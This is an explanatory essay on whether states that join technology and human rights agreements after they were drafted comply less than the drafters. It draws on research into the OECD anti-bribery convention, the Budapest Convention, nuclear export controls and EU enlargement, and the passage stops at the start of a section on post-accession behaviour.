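# Do States That Join Technology Agreements Later Comply Less Than the States That Wrote Them?

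## What it means to draft, to join and to comply

International rules on dangerous or cross-border technology usually start with a few states that make the technology or have already suffered from its misuse. They negotiate a text among themselves and then invite others to follow it. They need the others because forbidden trade tends to move to countries that don't check for it. If Germany refuses to sell a vacuum pump to a suspicious buyer, the buyer can try the next country that makes pumps. How well the rules work therefore depends a good deal on whether the states that join later keep them as well as the states that wrote them. Governments now face the same question over frontier AI safety commitments, in which a small circle of states and companies wrote promises about testing, securing or restricting the most capable AI models.

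Most of the evidence comes from three older regimes. One is the OECD Anti-Bribery Convention, in force since 1999, which requires its parties to make bribing foreign officials in international business a crime. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy market economies, runs peer reviews in which the parties assess one another's records. Thirty-three states signed the convention in December 1997, and 13 more had joined by August 2024.

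The Budapest Convention on Cybercrime requires its parties to outlaw offences such as breaking into computers and to help one another collect electronic evidence. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation that now has 46 member states, decided in 1997 to negotiate it and opened it for signature in November 2001. The organisation's *Milestones* page now lists 82 parties.

Members of the nuclear export control groups, the Zangger Committee of 1971 and the Nuclear Suppliers Group of 1975, agree on the conditions a buyer must meet before they sell it reactors, fuel or related equipment. Seven governments founded the Nuclear Suppliers Group after India exploded a nuclear device in 1974, and 48 now take part, according to the group's history in *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of the Argentine Republic* (International Atomic Energy Agency, 2026).

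### Signing, ratifying, acceding, adhering

The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) sets out how a state becomes bound by a treaty. It distinguishes several acts that newspapers tend to group together as "signing up".

Signature puts a government's name to a finished text. That can be enough to bind it to a routine treaty between two countries, but large treaties normally require a further step. The 33 governments that signed the OECD convention on 17 December 1997 were not bound by its obligations that day. In the meantime, a signatory has one modest duty, which is to avoid acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose until it makes clear that it does not intend to become a party.

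Ratification makes a treaty binding on a state, and it usually comes after a vote in the national parliament. Iceland was the first to ratify the OECD convention, eight months after signing, and Ireland did not ratify until September 2003. Delays like Ireland's are common enough that researchers study them. Korula (1992), in *Post-Negotiation Impasses in the Environmental Domain*, examined 61 environmental treaties that European countries entered into between 1972 and 1992, and compared each country's average delay with its wealth, its spending on environmental research and the strength of public concern.

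A state that did not sign a treaty can join it by accession. WIPO, the UN agency for intellectual property, describes this in its treaty glossary as accepting an offer to join a treaty "already negotiated and signed by other states", and it has the same legal effect as ratification. A state outside the Council of Europe that did not help write the Budapest Convention can accede only if invited, and the existing parties must first consent unanimously to the invitation. Under the Council of Europe's *Accession by States which are not member States* (2022), the invitation lapses after five years if the state does not act on it. Papua New Guinea completed the process on 6 May 2026 by handing over its instrument of accession, the formal document of consent, with effect from 1 September.

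Adherence is much lighter. The Nuclear Suppliers Group has no treaty, only guidelines that its members promise to apply through their own export laws. A government outside the group becomes an adherent by writing to the head of the IAEA to declare that it will follow the guidelines, as Namibia did in December 2016. The group's *Adherence* page lists six such governments. The group does not verify their declarations and gives adherents no rights in return, although a record of adherence counts in a state's favour if it later applies for full participation.

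### Who counts as a drafter

The United Nations convention defines a "negotiating State" as one that "took part in the drawing up and adoption of the text". This definition is broad because two thirds of the states present at an international conference can adopt a text, so a state that opposed a clause and lost the vote can still count as a negotiator.

Signing a convention is also weak evidence of having influenced its text. Five of the 33 original signatories of the OECD convention (Argentina, Brazil, Bulgaria, Chile and Slovakia) were not OECD members at the time. They signed on the same day as the United States, which had outlawed foreign bribery by its own companies twenty years earlier and wanted its competitors to do the same. Bulgaria probably had less influence on the text than the United States did.

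Whether a state ratified or acceded to a treaty does not always show whether it helped write it. Any member of the Council of Europe may sign and ratify the Budapest Convention, including members that joined after the text was finished. Monaco joined the organisation in 2004, three years after the negotiations ended, and still became a party by signing and ratifying, as France did. Australia, by contrast, acceded to the OECD's anti-bribery convention in 1999 because it missed the signing, according to the Dutch government's treaty register (Verdragenbank's *Convention on combating bribery of foreign public officials in international business transactions*). Yet it had been a member of the OECD, which produced the text, since 1971 (Verdragenbank's *Convention on the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development*). Some drafters also never became parties, such as Ireland and South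 Africa in the case of the Budapest Convention.

Drafters and joiners of the nuclear guidelines are hard to tell apart because the text keeps changing. The seven founders met in 1975, more governments joined the talks from 1976, and the group published its first guidelines in 1978. It added a second set in 1992, on dual-use goods (goods with both nuclear and ordinary industrial uses), and in 2013 it finished a review that produced 54 amendments to its control lists. Since the group decides by consensus, a government that joined in the 1990s is a late joiner to the 1978 rules but a drafter of everything adopted after it arrived.

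The most workable distinction is whether a state took part in negotiating the text. A drafting state did, whether or not it later ratified, while an acceding state joined a finished text that it did not negotiate. Australia therefore counts as a drafting state for the OECD convention, which leaves 12 later joiners instead of 13, and Monaco counts as an acceding state despite its signature. The distinction is still crude, since it puts Bulgaria and the United States in the same group. Testing whether influence over a text makes a state comply with it would require a finer measure, such as a record of whose wording survived the negotiation.

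### Laws, cases and conduct

"Compliance" can mean at least three things, and a state may do well on one and badly on another.

Legal implementation, meaning whether the state has passed the laws that the agreement requires, is the easiest to see. Enforcement is the use of those laws, for example by investigating a company, prosecuting a hacker or refusing an export licence. Another measure is whether the rule changes the conduct it was meant to change, such as whether companies pay fewer bribes. Simmons (2010), in *Treaty Compliance and Violation*, a review of the political science research, calls this effectiveness and separates it from compliance. A government can comply fully with a treaty that requires very little of it, and little will change. In her example, the number of women in a country's parliament is better evidence of whether the Convention on the Political Rights of Women works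 than of whether the country obeys it.

A state can be bound by an agreement before it has the laws to carry it out. The OECD's *Convention on Combating Bribery of Foreign Public Officials in International Business Transactions* (2024), a list of every party's dates, gives 15 February 1999 as the date the convention entered into force for the United Kingdom and 14 February 2002 as the date the British implementing legislation did. For three years less a day, Britain was a full party without the legislation that the OECD counts as implementing the convention.

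States that join a treaty may not comply with it. Simmons describes a study by the legal scholar Oona Hathaway, who found that countries that had ratified the Convention Against Torture were as likely to torture as countries that had not, and perhaps more likely.

Enforcement figures are hard to interpret even when they are reliable. The Nuclear Suppliers Group reports that almost all licence refusals by its members have concerned states with nuclear programmes outside international inspection, and there are few such states. A small member with an exemplary export law may therefore never receive an application it should refuse, and its record will show no refusals, just like that of a member that approves every application. A high number of prosecutions is also ambiguous, because it may reflect energetic prosecutors or a lot of bribery.

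A country's laws also don't show by themselves that joining made a difference, because many governments have borrowed from the Budapest Convention without taking on its obligations. According to the Council of Europe's *Benefits of acceding* page, more than 164 countries have used it as a guideline or model law, about twice the number of parties.

### Why early and late members are hard to compare

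The states that wrote an agreement differ from those that joined later in several ways besides authorship, so comparing the number of laws or prosecutions in each group doesn't by itself show whether authorship affects compliance.

One difference is the opportunity to comply, which depends on how many years the rule has bound a state and how often the state encounters the conduct that the rule covers. Late joiners are bound from a later date. Under the United Nations convention, a treaty does not normally apply to anything that ended before it entered into force for the state, so a country that joined in 2017 has no duty under the treaty to prosecute a bribe from 2005.

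An invented example shows how much this can matter. Two groups of ten states have the same laws, the same number of companies trading abroad and equally willing prosecutors. One group comes under an anti-bribery treaty at the start of 2000 and the other at the start of 2010. Each state needs four years before its first case can reach a verdict, because the police have to learn the work and investigations are slow. After that, it concludes one case every five years on average, at random intervals. Someone then compares the two groups' enforcement records at the end of 2019.

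| | Joined 2000 | Joined 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Years under the treaty | 20 | 10 |
| Years in which cases can conclude | 16 | 6 |
| Average cases per state | 3.2 | 1.2 |
| Cases per state per year under the treaty | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| States (of ten) likely to have no case at all | 0 or 1 | 3 |

The two groups have similar records when compared after the same number of years under the treaty. At the end of 2009, the earlier group had 1.2 cases per state, the same as the later group, and would have had about three members with none. The later group looks lax in the overall totals, with little more than a third of the cases and three of its ten members apparently never having enforced the treaty. Dividing by years under the treaty narrows the gap but doesn't close it, because the four slow years make up 40% of the later group's record and only 20% of the earlier group's.

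If the later joiners also have half as many companies trading abroad, each concludes a case every ten years. The average falls to 0.6 cases per state, and five or six of the ten will probably have no concluded cases. This gap remains in the same-age comparison, even though no state in the example has become less willing to comply.

In practice, late joiners often have fewer relevant companies and are often poorer. The Council of Europe's *State of signatures, ratifications and accessions to the Convention on Cybercrime* (2026) lists 14 recent accessions, including Benin, Kiribati, Rwanda and Vanuatu, and New Zealand is the only rich country among them. Most members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group mainly buy nuclear goods. Comparing states the same number of years after they joined also has a weakness, because a country that joins in 2020 finds model laws, training courses and experienced foreign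 prosecutors that nobody had in 2000, so its first ten years should be easier.

The other big difference is that states choose whether to join, and when. These choices can create a selection effect, a difference in compliance that comes from the choices and not from the agreement or from authorship. It can make joiners look more or less compliant than drafters. When joining demands a lot of a state, insincere governments tend to stay out. Some groups set an entry condition, something a state must do or show before admission. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, for example, considers whether an applicant already has a working export control law, so a new member is likely to look good on legal implementation from its first day. When joining demands little, insincere governments can join too. Simmons cites James Vreeland's argument that some repressive governments ratified the torture convention as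 a concession to political opponents at home.

Brazil at first stayed out of the Budapest Convention, partly on the ground that it had not taken part in the drafting, and began to accede only in December 2019, according to EU Cyber Direct, a European project on cyber diplomacy. A study of the parties' records would therefore have left Brazil out during the years when it objected most and included it only after it had changed its position.

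States also choose whether to help write an agreement. Simmons reports work by Judith Kelley on the International Criminal Court, in which the "like-minded" countries that had backed the court hardest during the negotiations were among those that tended to ratify. If such states later comply, the reason may be that they helped draft the rule, or simply that they wanted it from the start.

Research on world trade shows how much a result can depend on which countries are counted as participants. Andrew Rose found that countries that joined the world trade regime had trade patterns largely indistinguishable from those of countries that had not. Judith Goldstein and her co-authors then included colonies, dependencies and newly independent states that had taken part without formal membership, and found a clear positive effect. Simmons adds that neither study dealt with why countries joined. Statistical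 methods for that problem exist, but she calls them "highly imperfect".

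## The case that non-drafters comply less

The simplest answer is that states comply better with rules they wrote than with rules other states wrote. Governments left out of a negotiation sometimes make this argument themselves. India, for example, gives its absence from the drafting as one reason for staying outside the Budapest Convention. The view combines separate claims about how hard it is to change the law, loyalty to a text and the motives of latecomers, and one may be right while another is wrong. Much of the evidence comes from human rights treaties, because researchers have decades of data on them for nearly every country.

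### Rules that fit their authors

Negotiators try to agree on a text that their own parliament can easily pass. The United States already had a foreign bribery law, so the OECD convention required fewer changes there than in countries without one. An acceding state takes on a text that fits other countries' statutes, courts and police forces, and it may have to change its own substantially to comply.

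In *Mobilizing for Human Rights*, Simmons (2009) treats the distance between a treaty and what a government already wants as one of the main considerations when governments decide whether to ratify. The smaller the distance, the less a government has to change and the more likely it is to commit. She writes that many states ratify readily because they took part in the negotiations and broadly favour the result.

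Simmons's clearest evidence that a bad fit burdens a state comes from legal systems. In common law countries, such as England and most of its former colonies, judges develop much of the law case by case. A treaty reaches them as a finished code from outside, and the government cannot easily predict how independent judges will interpret it. Simmons estimated how various features of a country affected its chance of ratifying a treaty in each year that it had not yet done so. For five of the six main United Nations human rights treaties, common law countries ratified at roughly a third to a half of the rate of otherwise similar countries. When they did ratify, they entered more reservations, which are formal statements exempting a state from part of a treaty.

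But these countries faced this difficulty even when they had helped draft the treaty. Britain helped negotiate the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, one of the six treaties, and then took ten years to ratify it. The United States took decades, although the covenant strongly resembles its own Bill of Rights. The difficulty depended on how well the treaty fitted the country's legal system, and helping to draft it did not guarantee a good fit.

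Latecomers cannot reopen a text, but they can use reservations to opt out of clauses that clash with their own law. Poor countries seldom do. Simmons found that richer countries were more likely to enter reservations, probably because it takes lawyers to compare a treaty with domestic law. Burundi, Cambodia and Uzbekistan ratified all six treaties without a single reservation. She names the same three as countries that ratified everything but are not models of respect for human dignity. Uzbekistan was not yet independent when governments wrote the treaties. It may have accepted them all without reservations more because it expected to change little than because they suited it well.

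Costs like these often fail to deter the states whose practices are furthest from the text. Hathaway argues in *The Cost of Commitment* that this is because a government considers both the cost of changing its practices and the likelihood that it will have to bear that cost. Suppose, with invented numbers, that full compliance would cost a government 10 and that joining would bring it 2 in praise or aid. If the chance of being made to comply is one in ten, the expected cost is 1 and the government joins. If the chance is one in two, the expected cost is 5 and it stays out.

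This fits the odd order in which some states ratified the Convention Against Torture. Afghanistan, Colombia and Mexico, all known for regular state-sponsored torture, ratified it in 1987. Belgium and Iceland, with much better records, waited until the second half of the 1990s.

Distance from the text leads to poor compliance mainly where promises are easy to make. Non-drafters are not always further from the text than drafters, because a drafting state that argued for a different rule and lost can be as far from it as a state that never attended the negotiations.

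### A stake in the text

Another argument is that people look after what they helped to make. The legal scholar Thomas Franck's *The Power of Legitimacy among Nations* (1990) offers a theory that seems to support this. States usually follow international rules, even though no world police force enforces most of them. Franck attributed this to legitimacy, meaning that states are drawn to comply with a rule when they believe it came about through a proper process. A state that negotiated an agreement has seen that process first-hand, while a state that accedes later has to trust that it was proper.

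Franck's theory does not quite say that drafters comply better, though. People routinely accept laws passed before they were born, and a government can likewise regard a negotiation as fair without having attended it. The theory applies best to states that think they deserved a seat and didn't get one, which is India's complaint. It gives much less reason to expect noncompliance from a small country that never wanted to take part.

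In *The Politics of Treaty Signature*, Elsig and Milewicz describe how diplomats could become attached to a text they negotiate. Diplomats gain professionally from an agreement that contains their own wording. After months of trading concessions, they also find it awkward to walk away. Elsig and Milewicz take their examples from the Cartagena Protocol, a treaty on trade in genetically modified organisms. The deputy head of Brazil's delegation recalled being happy with one article because it matched, almost word for word, instructions from his capital that the delegation had hesitated to put forward.

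To test the idea, Elsig and Milewicz collected the signing and ratification dates of 193 states for 52 treaties concluded between 1990 and 2005. They had no direct record of what each state contributed to the drafting, so they used its number of diplomats as a proxy. Treaty talks usually split into several drafting groups that meet at the same time, and a larger delegation can attend more of them. Their broad measure was the size of each state's mission to the United Nations in New York. For 13 prominent treaties, they also found the size of each state's delegation at the negotiations.

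States with more diplomats were more likely to sign. Each additional member of the New York mission raised the likelihood of signing by 0.8 to 1.9 per cent, depending on which other factors the model included. A state with 19 representatives was 1.14 to 1.37 times as likely to sign as a state with two. Each extra delegate at the 13 prominent negotiations raised the likelihood by 1.5 to 5.3 per cent. A state with the largest delegation, 52 people, was 2 to 15 times as likely to sign as a state with none, so this estimate depends heavily on the choice of model.

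By contrast, the size of the New York mission had no significant effect on ratification, and delegation size had an effect in only one version of the analysis. Elsig and Milewicz had expected this, since diplomats have little role once a treaty reaches a parliament. Country rankings show a similar difference, with established Western democracies dominating the list of most frequent signers and the newly democratic states of eastern Europe leading the list of ratifiers. Within three months of the attacks of 11 September 2001, the number of signatories to the UN convention against the financing of terrorism rose from 42 to 131, but ratification was then slow in many of those states.

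So the attachment that forms among diplomats seems to fade over the several steps between a signature and a prosecution, before it reaches the officials who would have to act on it. Even the effect on signing may be a selection effect. Elsig and Milewicz allowed for each state's wealth and tested for its power, but not for how much its government cared about the subject. A government that cared more might both send a larger delegation and be more likely to sign.

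A laboratory experiment deals with that problem much better. Dal Bó, Foster and Putterman (2010), in *Institutions and Behavior*, asked whether people respond differently to the same rule depending on who chose it. Participants in anonymous groups of four played ten rounds of a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by cheating whatever the other does, but both do better if neither cheats than if both do. Two cooperators earned 50 points each, and two cheats earned 40 each. If only one player cheated, the cheat earned 60 and the other player earned 10.

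The groups then voted on whether to fine anyone who cheated a cooperating partner. The fine would cut the cheat's 60 points to 48. A computer then decided at random whether to count the votes. If it ignored them, it chose at random whether to impose the fine. The players learned whether their votes had counted and whether the fine applied, and then played ten more rounds.

The random override matters because people who vote for a fine may already be more cooperative. It let Dal Bó and colleagues compare people who had voted the same way and faced the same fine, and who differed only in whether the group or the computer had chosen it. The fine's effect on cooperation was 40 per cent larger when the group had chosen it. The researchers also checked whether players cooperated more because the result showed that others in the group favoured cooperation, and concluded that this did not explain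 the difference.

Dal Bó and colleagues cite earlier field work by Pranab Bardhan, who found that farmers broke irrigation rules less often when they had made the rules themselves. Making irrigation rules is closer to treaty drafting than playing a computer game is. But villages where people get on well may be better at both writing rules and keeping them, a problem the experiment was designed to remove.

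The experiment is good evidence that consent matters to compliance, but none of the players wrote the rule. The researchers set the size of the fine and the conduct it punished, and the players could only accept or reject it, which is the same choice an acceding state has with a finished treaty. The players whose vote had counted therefore resemble a government that joins freely, whether or not it drafted the text. Those who received the fine from the computer resemble a government that joins because a powerful neighbour or lender insists. The result has little bearing on whether drafters comply better, unless acceding states join under pressure more often than drafters do.

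The laboratory findings also may not apply to governments. The players who voted had to obey only minutes later, whereas a prosecutor deciding in 2020 whether to open a bribery case has probably never met the diplomats who negotiated in 1997. Dal Bó and colleagues suggest that their findings may be most useful for small settings such as villages and firms.

The effect of having chosen a rule may also depend on the kind of rule. With the fine in place, a player gained by cooperating only if the partner was at least 94 per cent likely to cooperate too, so the decision depended heavily on what each expected of the other. *The Democracy Effect*, a later study, confirmed the result in the 2010 data with a new statistical method. It found no benefit from having chosen the rule in a different experiment, where people did a task and their pay did not depend on anyone else's effort. Two experiments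 are limited evidence, but if the pattern carries over to states, a sense of having chosen the rule should matter most for agreements like export controls, where suppliers depend on one another's restraint.

### Joining for appearance

One reason to expect later joiners to comply less comes from sociology. In 1977 John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued that organisations often adopt formal structures because others expect them to, then keep those structures separate from their daily work. A company may have an ethics office that nobody consults. Similarly, a government can pass a cybercrime law because modern states are expected to have one, but never train a prosecutor to use it.

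In 1983, Tolbert and Zucker applied this kind of thinking to American cities that adopted civil service rules between 1880 and 1935. Under these rules, cities hired staff on merit rather than through political connections. Until about 1915, a city's characteristics predicted whether it adopted the rules, which suggests that these cities had particular problems the rules might solve. After that, those characteristics no longer predicted adoption. Tolbert and Zucker concluded that merit hiring had by then become the accepted way to run a city, and that cities adopted it for that reason.

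This study is probably the most influential evidence that early and late adopters act from different motives, but it measured adoption, not whether cities followed the rules. A city that introduced merit hiring in 1930 to look respectable may still have hired on merit. The failure of city characteristics to predict adoption does not show that cities didn't use the rules.

Later research also found more ordinary political causes for the reforms. *Urban Armageddon or Politics as Usual?* examined 252 cities between 1900 and 1940 and found that factors such as city size, the length of officials' terms, the share of foreign-born residents and state law largely determined when and where reform occurred. It analysed the whole period together, so it does not rule out that these influences weakened over time. *Civil Service Adoption in America* stresses city employees' political influence and gives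 examples of places where their organisations brought about the reform. Workers who had campaigned for job protection would presumably notice if the city ignored it.

Simmons distinguishes governments in the same way for treaties. Sincere ratifiers value a treaty's content and expect to comply. Strategic ratifiers join because others are joining and they want to avoid criticism, or because they want a short-term reward. She calls strategic ratifiers false positives because they ratify without much commitment to the content. She also describes false negatives, governments that support a treaty in principle but do not ratify it because of obstacles at home, such as a demanding vote in parliament or a federal system whose provinces object.

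Simmons finds that, in any given year, countries that had been democratic since the World Wars were about three times as likely as countries that had never been democratic to ratify the two broad covenants of 1966, on civil and political rights and on economic, social and cultural rights. For later treaties on torture, women's rights and children's rights, that lead disappeared, and new democracies tended to ratify fastest. For most of the treaties, governments that had never been democratic were more likely to ratify the longer their leader had been in office. She suspects that these leaders wanted the praise and expected a successor to deal with the consequences.

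Governments also copied their neighbours. Ratification of the civil and political covenant, the torture convention and the children's convention clustered by region. To work out whether neighbours were persuading one another or just ratifying to avoid standing out, Simmons looked at where and when the copying was strongest. Persuasion should work best where governments already share standards and meet often, and it should build up over time. She found nearly the opposite. For the civil and political covenant and the torture convention, copying was strongest in regions where practices differed most. It was also stronger in regions with no human rights agreements of their own, and for most of the treaties it faded or reversed after about 1990, as information about governments' behaviour improved. Her results on press freedom varied more from treaty to treaty. On the whole, the evidence favours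 the less sincere explanation.

A late ratification date is still a poor guide to motive, because false negatives also join late and often comply well. Switzerland, for example, was among the last few states to ratify the children's convention, in 1997, partly because of its federal system. Simmons also holds that most governments ratify treaties because they value them and plan to keep them, and that insincere ratification should become rarer as it becomes easier to expose. An insincere government also cannot be sure of escaping the consequences. Augusto Pinochet's government in Chile ratified the torture convention in 1988, and ten years later, after his arrest in London, British judges relied on that convention in deciding whether he could face extradition.

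The best-known evidence that states join treaties without complying is Hathaway (2002), *Do Human Rights Treaties Make a Difference?*, the study mentioned earlier in connection with torture. It covers 166 countries over nearly forty years and measures their conduct rather than their laws. To measure torture, for example, Hathaway and a researcher read the US State Department's annual country reports and scored each country from 1 (little or no torture) to 5 (widespread torture). She first compared average scores for years in which countries had ratified a treaty with scores for years in which they had not. Lower figures are better on every measure in the table.

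| Treaty | What the figure measures | Ratified | Not ratified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covenant on Civil and Political Rights | Limits on civil liberties (1 to 7) | 3.77 | 4.66 |
| Covenant on Civil and Political Rights | Unfair trials (1 to 4) | 2.15 | 2.42 |
| Convention on the Political Rights of Women | Men's share of seats in parliament | 91% | 93% |
| Convention Against Torture | Torture (1 to 5) | 2.70 | 2.76 |
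| American torture convention | Torture (1 to 5) | 3.26 | 2.96 |
| African Charter on Human Rights | Torture (1 to 5) | 2.99 | 2.65 |

Countries that had ratified the worldwide treaties did slightly better on average than those that had not, and much better on civil liberties. Those that had ratified the two regional treaties in the table did worse on torture than neighbours that could have ratified them but had not. Countries with one of the highest genocide ratings had ratified the Genocide Convention almost as often as those with no recorded genocide, at about 47 per cent compared with roughly half.

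Hathaway then controlled for other influences on a country's record, including war, income, democracy, population and the previous year's score. Ratifying was not reliably linked to better conduct for any treaty. Ratifying the genocide and torture conventions was linked to worse conduct than expected, but the genocide result appeared only when she included a separate adjustment for each country, and the torture result only when she left that adjustment out. Full democracies that ratified did better than expected on genocide, women's seats in parliament and one measure of civil liberties, but worse on torture.

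She explains the poor results by noting that ratification also expresses a position. A government whose conduct few people check can get credit for taking the right position without changing what it does, and the credit may even reduce the pressure to change. She acknowledges that countries with bad records may be more inclined to ratify, or that ratifying may bring more scrutiny and so more recorded abuses. Simmons, who used several methods and measures in her book, concluded that ratification improves rights on average, above all in countries that are neither stable democracies nor stable autocracies. Hug and Wegmann (2013), in *Complying with human rights*, attribute some of the disagreement in this literature to its statistical methods. They point out that many studies assume a treaty has the same effect on a country with atrocious practices as on one that already treats its citizens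 well and has little room to improve.

A more basic limitation of Hathaway's study is that it compares states that ratified with states that did not, and both groups include drafting states. It shows that many states join and do not comply where nobody is checking, but it cannot show that acceding states do this more often than drafters.

Human rights treaties are also unusual because other states usually lose nothing when a government tortures its own citizens and, as Hug and Wegmann note, do not retaliate by abusing their own people. Breaches of rules on cross-border technology and trade harm companies abroad. Honest companies lose contracts to those that bribe, and careful suppliers lose sales to careless ones. They have reason to watch and complain, so joining for show should be riskier. But cheating is also more profitable, because a lax state's own companies gain from it. Simmons's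 earlier work on international monetary rules, which Hathaway cites, found that states did change their behaviour where information on compliance was easy to get and markets could punish a breach. This suggests that scrutiny can outweigh the profit from cheating, at least in finance.

### What the objections leave standing

None of these studies compares how drafting and acceding states enforce the same agreement, so the view that non-drafters comply less is still mostly a prediction. Records of actual agreements could contradict parts of it.

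If the main problem is the burden of changing domestic law, states that join later should be slow to pass the required laws but catch up over time. Drafting states that disliked the final text should also be slow. A later joiner whose law already resembled the text, perhaps because it had borrowed from the text before joining, should have little trouble.

There is good evidence for loyalty to a text only up to the point of signature, and the experiment on voting supports an effect of consent more than one of authorship. The claim would need evidence that acceding states enforce less than drafting states with similar laws, wealth, trade and years under the treaty, and that the gap is widest among those that wanted a seat in the drafting and were refused one. This pattern would be hard to detect among forty or so countries.

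Joining for appearance is the most plausible of these explanations, and it is easier to recognise than the others. A state that joined for show should have laws much like the drafters', because laws are what outsiders see first. But it should carry out fewer investigations, prosecutions or licence refusals than expected given its opportunities to comply, and the shortfall should be largest where nobody reviews the record. A drafting state that signed to please its allies would show the same pattern, so this finding would count against latecomers only if insincere governments are more common among them. The pattern would also have to be distinguished from the effects of poverty, since a government with few trained prosecutors can pass a law in good faith and still bring no cases.

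## The case that entry conditions make later members comply as well

A government can join an agreement for the sake of appearance only if the existing members admit it without checking. Some agreements require later members to pass a test that the founders never took, because the founders wrote the rules and admitted themselves. A strict entry condition would have kept Britain out of the OECD convention until British implementing legislation was in force.

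An entry condition might improve later members' compliance by screening applicants, so that only states already willing and able to follow the rules get in. It might also change applicants' behavior, because a government that wants membership badly enough will pass the laws, hire the officials and close the state monopolies that existing members object to. Any later government that wants to reverse these changes will face opposition from the people who benefit from them. In both cases the new member complies when it joins, but if the condition only screens, the state would have behaved the same without it.

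The Nuclear Suppliers Group looks at an applicant's export law, and the Council of Europe expects states seeking to join the Budapest Convention to have at least a draft cybercrime law. But the best evidence on entry conditions comes from the European Union and the World Trade Organization (WTO).

### Newcomers to the European Union

Much EU law takes the form of directives, which set a goal and a deadline and leave each country to pass its own legislation. If a country passes its legislation late, gets it wrong or doesn't apply it, the European Commission, the EU's executive, sends a letter, then a formal statement called a reasoned opinion. It can finally take the country to the EU's Court of Justice, which can impose fines. Researchers can count these infringement cases to compare suspected breaches across all members over several decades.

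Eight post-communist countries joined the European Union in May 2004, along with Cyprus and Malta. Sedelmeier (2008), in *After conditionality*, found that during their first four years nearly every newcomer had a better record of complying with EU law than nearly every old member. The newcomers achieved this even though they had not written the laws, had built the offices to apply them almost from nothing, and had already received the membership that had persuaded them to adopt the laws.

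Börzel and Sedelmeier (2017), in *Larger and more law abiding?*, extended the comparison to every enlargement from 1973 to 2007, using more than 12,000 cases that had reached a reasoned opinion. For each year, they divided the newcomers' average number of reasoned opinions by the median among the older members. Raw counts from different decades are misleading because the number of EU laws that a country could break grew more than tenfold between 1978 and 2010. The ratio corrects for this growth because every member faced it at the same time. They began with the second year of membership, since a case takes time to reach a reasoned opinion.

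The table shows their results alongside a more recent count by the European Commission, which found 664 open infringement cases under single market law on 1 December 2025, excluding cases about legislation that was merely late. The last column gives the average per country for each group.

| Joined | Countries | Reasoned opinions in the first decade, against older members | Open cases per country, December 2025 |
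|---|---|---|---|
| 1958 (founders) | Belgium, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, Netherlands | | 28.3 |
| 1973 | Britain, Denmark, Ireland | Fewer | 17.0 (without Britain) |
| 1981 and 1986 | Greece, Portugal, Spain | More, over double by the sixth year | 39.0 |
| 1995 | Austria, Finland, Sweden | Fewer | 18.3 |
| 2004 and 2007 | Twelve countries, ten of them post-communist | Fewer | 22.5 |
| 2013 | Croatia | | 18.0 |

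The founders do not have the best record on either measure. Börzel and Sedelmeier name Italy and France among the long-standing laggards, and in December 2025 Italy had 44 open cases while Latvia had 8. Size explains some of this, since most newcomers are small and the Commission warns that the number of cases varies with a country's population and market. But size does not explain everything, because Britain was large and had one of the lowest rates.

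The countries that joined the EU in 1973 and 1995 complied well without the long inspection that the post-communist candidates went through, probably because most of them were rich and well administered. So the argument for entry conditions depends on comparing the southern countries with the eastern ones. Greece, Portugal and Spain joined after dictatorships, with weak administrations. The eastern countries had similar administrative weaknesses and were poorer, but complied much better. Börzel and Sedelmeier argue that this is because the eastern candidates had to adopt EU law before joining, while the Commission monitored and regularly assessed their progress.

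Börzel and Sedelmeier tested this idea with a statistical analysis of each newcomer's first ten years, controlling for the country's voting power in the EU, public support for membership, and either its wealth or the quality of its administration. When they measured compliance by the same ratio as in their main comparison, countries that had faced the entry test did better, but the difference could easily have been due to chance. When they measured it against the average for all members, the effect was significant only if they controlled for wealth instead of administrative quality. The effect was clear with either control only when they used absolute numbers of cases, the measure most exposed to changes over time. They call the evidence preliminary, and a contrast between three southern countries and a dozen eastern ones could have other causes.

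New members often negotiate exemptions that give them extra time to apply costly laws, and a state can't break a law from which it is exempt. The number of exemptions jumped after the enlargements of 1973, 1995 and 2004, but not after the southern enlargement, which matches the pattern in the table fairly well. Börzel and Sedelmeier doubt that exemptions explain the eastern record. The eastern countries had only slightly more exemptions than most old members. Many of these were restrictions that the old members had insisted on, such as limits on workers moving west, and they did not make compliance easier for the newcomers.

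### Good laws, poor enforcement

A good infringement record can hide poor enforcement. Falkner and Treib's *Three Worlds of Compliance or Four?* (2007) examined three employment directives in the Czech Republic, Hungary, Slovakia and Slovenia, one limiting working hours and two banning discrimination at work. It drew on interviews with officials and group discussions with people the laws affected or their representatives.

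The four countries did considerably better at putting the directives into national law than the fifteen older members had. All four passed the working time rules on time and mostly correctly, and Hungary and Slovenia passed anti-discrimination laws that went well beyond what the EU required. The exception was the Czech Republic, whose parliament rejected a comprehensive anti-discrimination law in 2006.

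Enforcement was much worse. Hospital staff worked far beyond the legal limit. Employers avoided hiring younger women because they might become pregnant. Few employees complained, because they did not know their rights or feared losing their jobs. A Czech employee who went to court could wait up to three years for a first ruling. Labour inspectors concentrated on workplace safety and undeclared work. Falkner and Treib placed the four countries in a "world of dead letters", where governments pass laws that have little effect in practice.

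They put Italy, a founding member, and Ireland, which joined in 1973, in the same group. They also found that the obstacles to applying EU law in the four countries hampered the countries' own laws too. Weak courts and inspectorates would explain that better than resentment of foreign rules. They looked for signs that governments were complying less in revenge for the pressure they had faced before entry, and found none.

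Still, their findings expose a weakness in the infringement figures. The Commission can see whether a country has passed a law, but it relies heavily on complaints from citizens, companies and campaign groups to learn that nobody applies it. In Hungary, 17 per cent of employees belonged to a trade union in 2004, compared with around 80 per cent in Denmark and Sweden. Where few people complain, breaches go unrecorded and the country looks more compliant than it is.

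Börzel and Sedelmeier reply that infringement cases cover poor application as well as missing laws. They cite work by Asya Zhelyazkova and colleagues on how countries applied 24 directives in four policy areas. Unenforced laws were no more common in the new members than in the old ones, except in social policy, the area Falkner and Treib had studied. Börzel and Sedelmeier accept that it may be too early to rule the problem out. For now, the EU evidence that later members implement rules well in law is stronger than the evidence that they enforce them well. Entry conditions might well produce this pattern, since an inspector can read a statute more easily than monitor a hospital's shifts for a year.

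### After the door closes behind them

Once a country has joined, the members can no longer threaten to keep it out. If candidates had behaved well only to gain admission, their records should have worsened afterwards.

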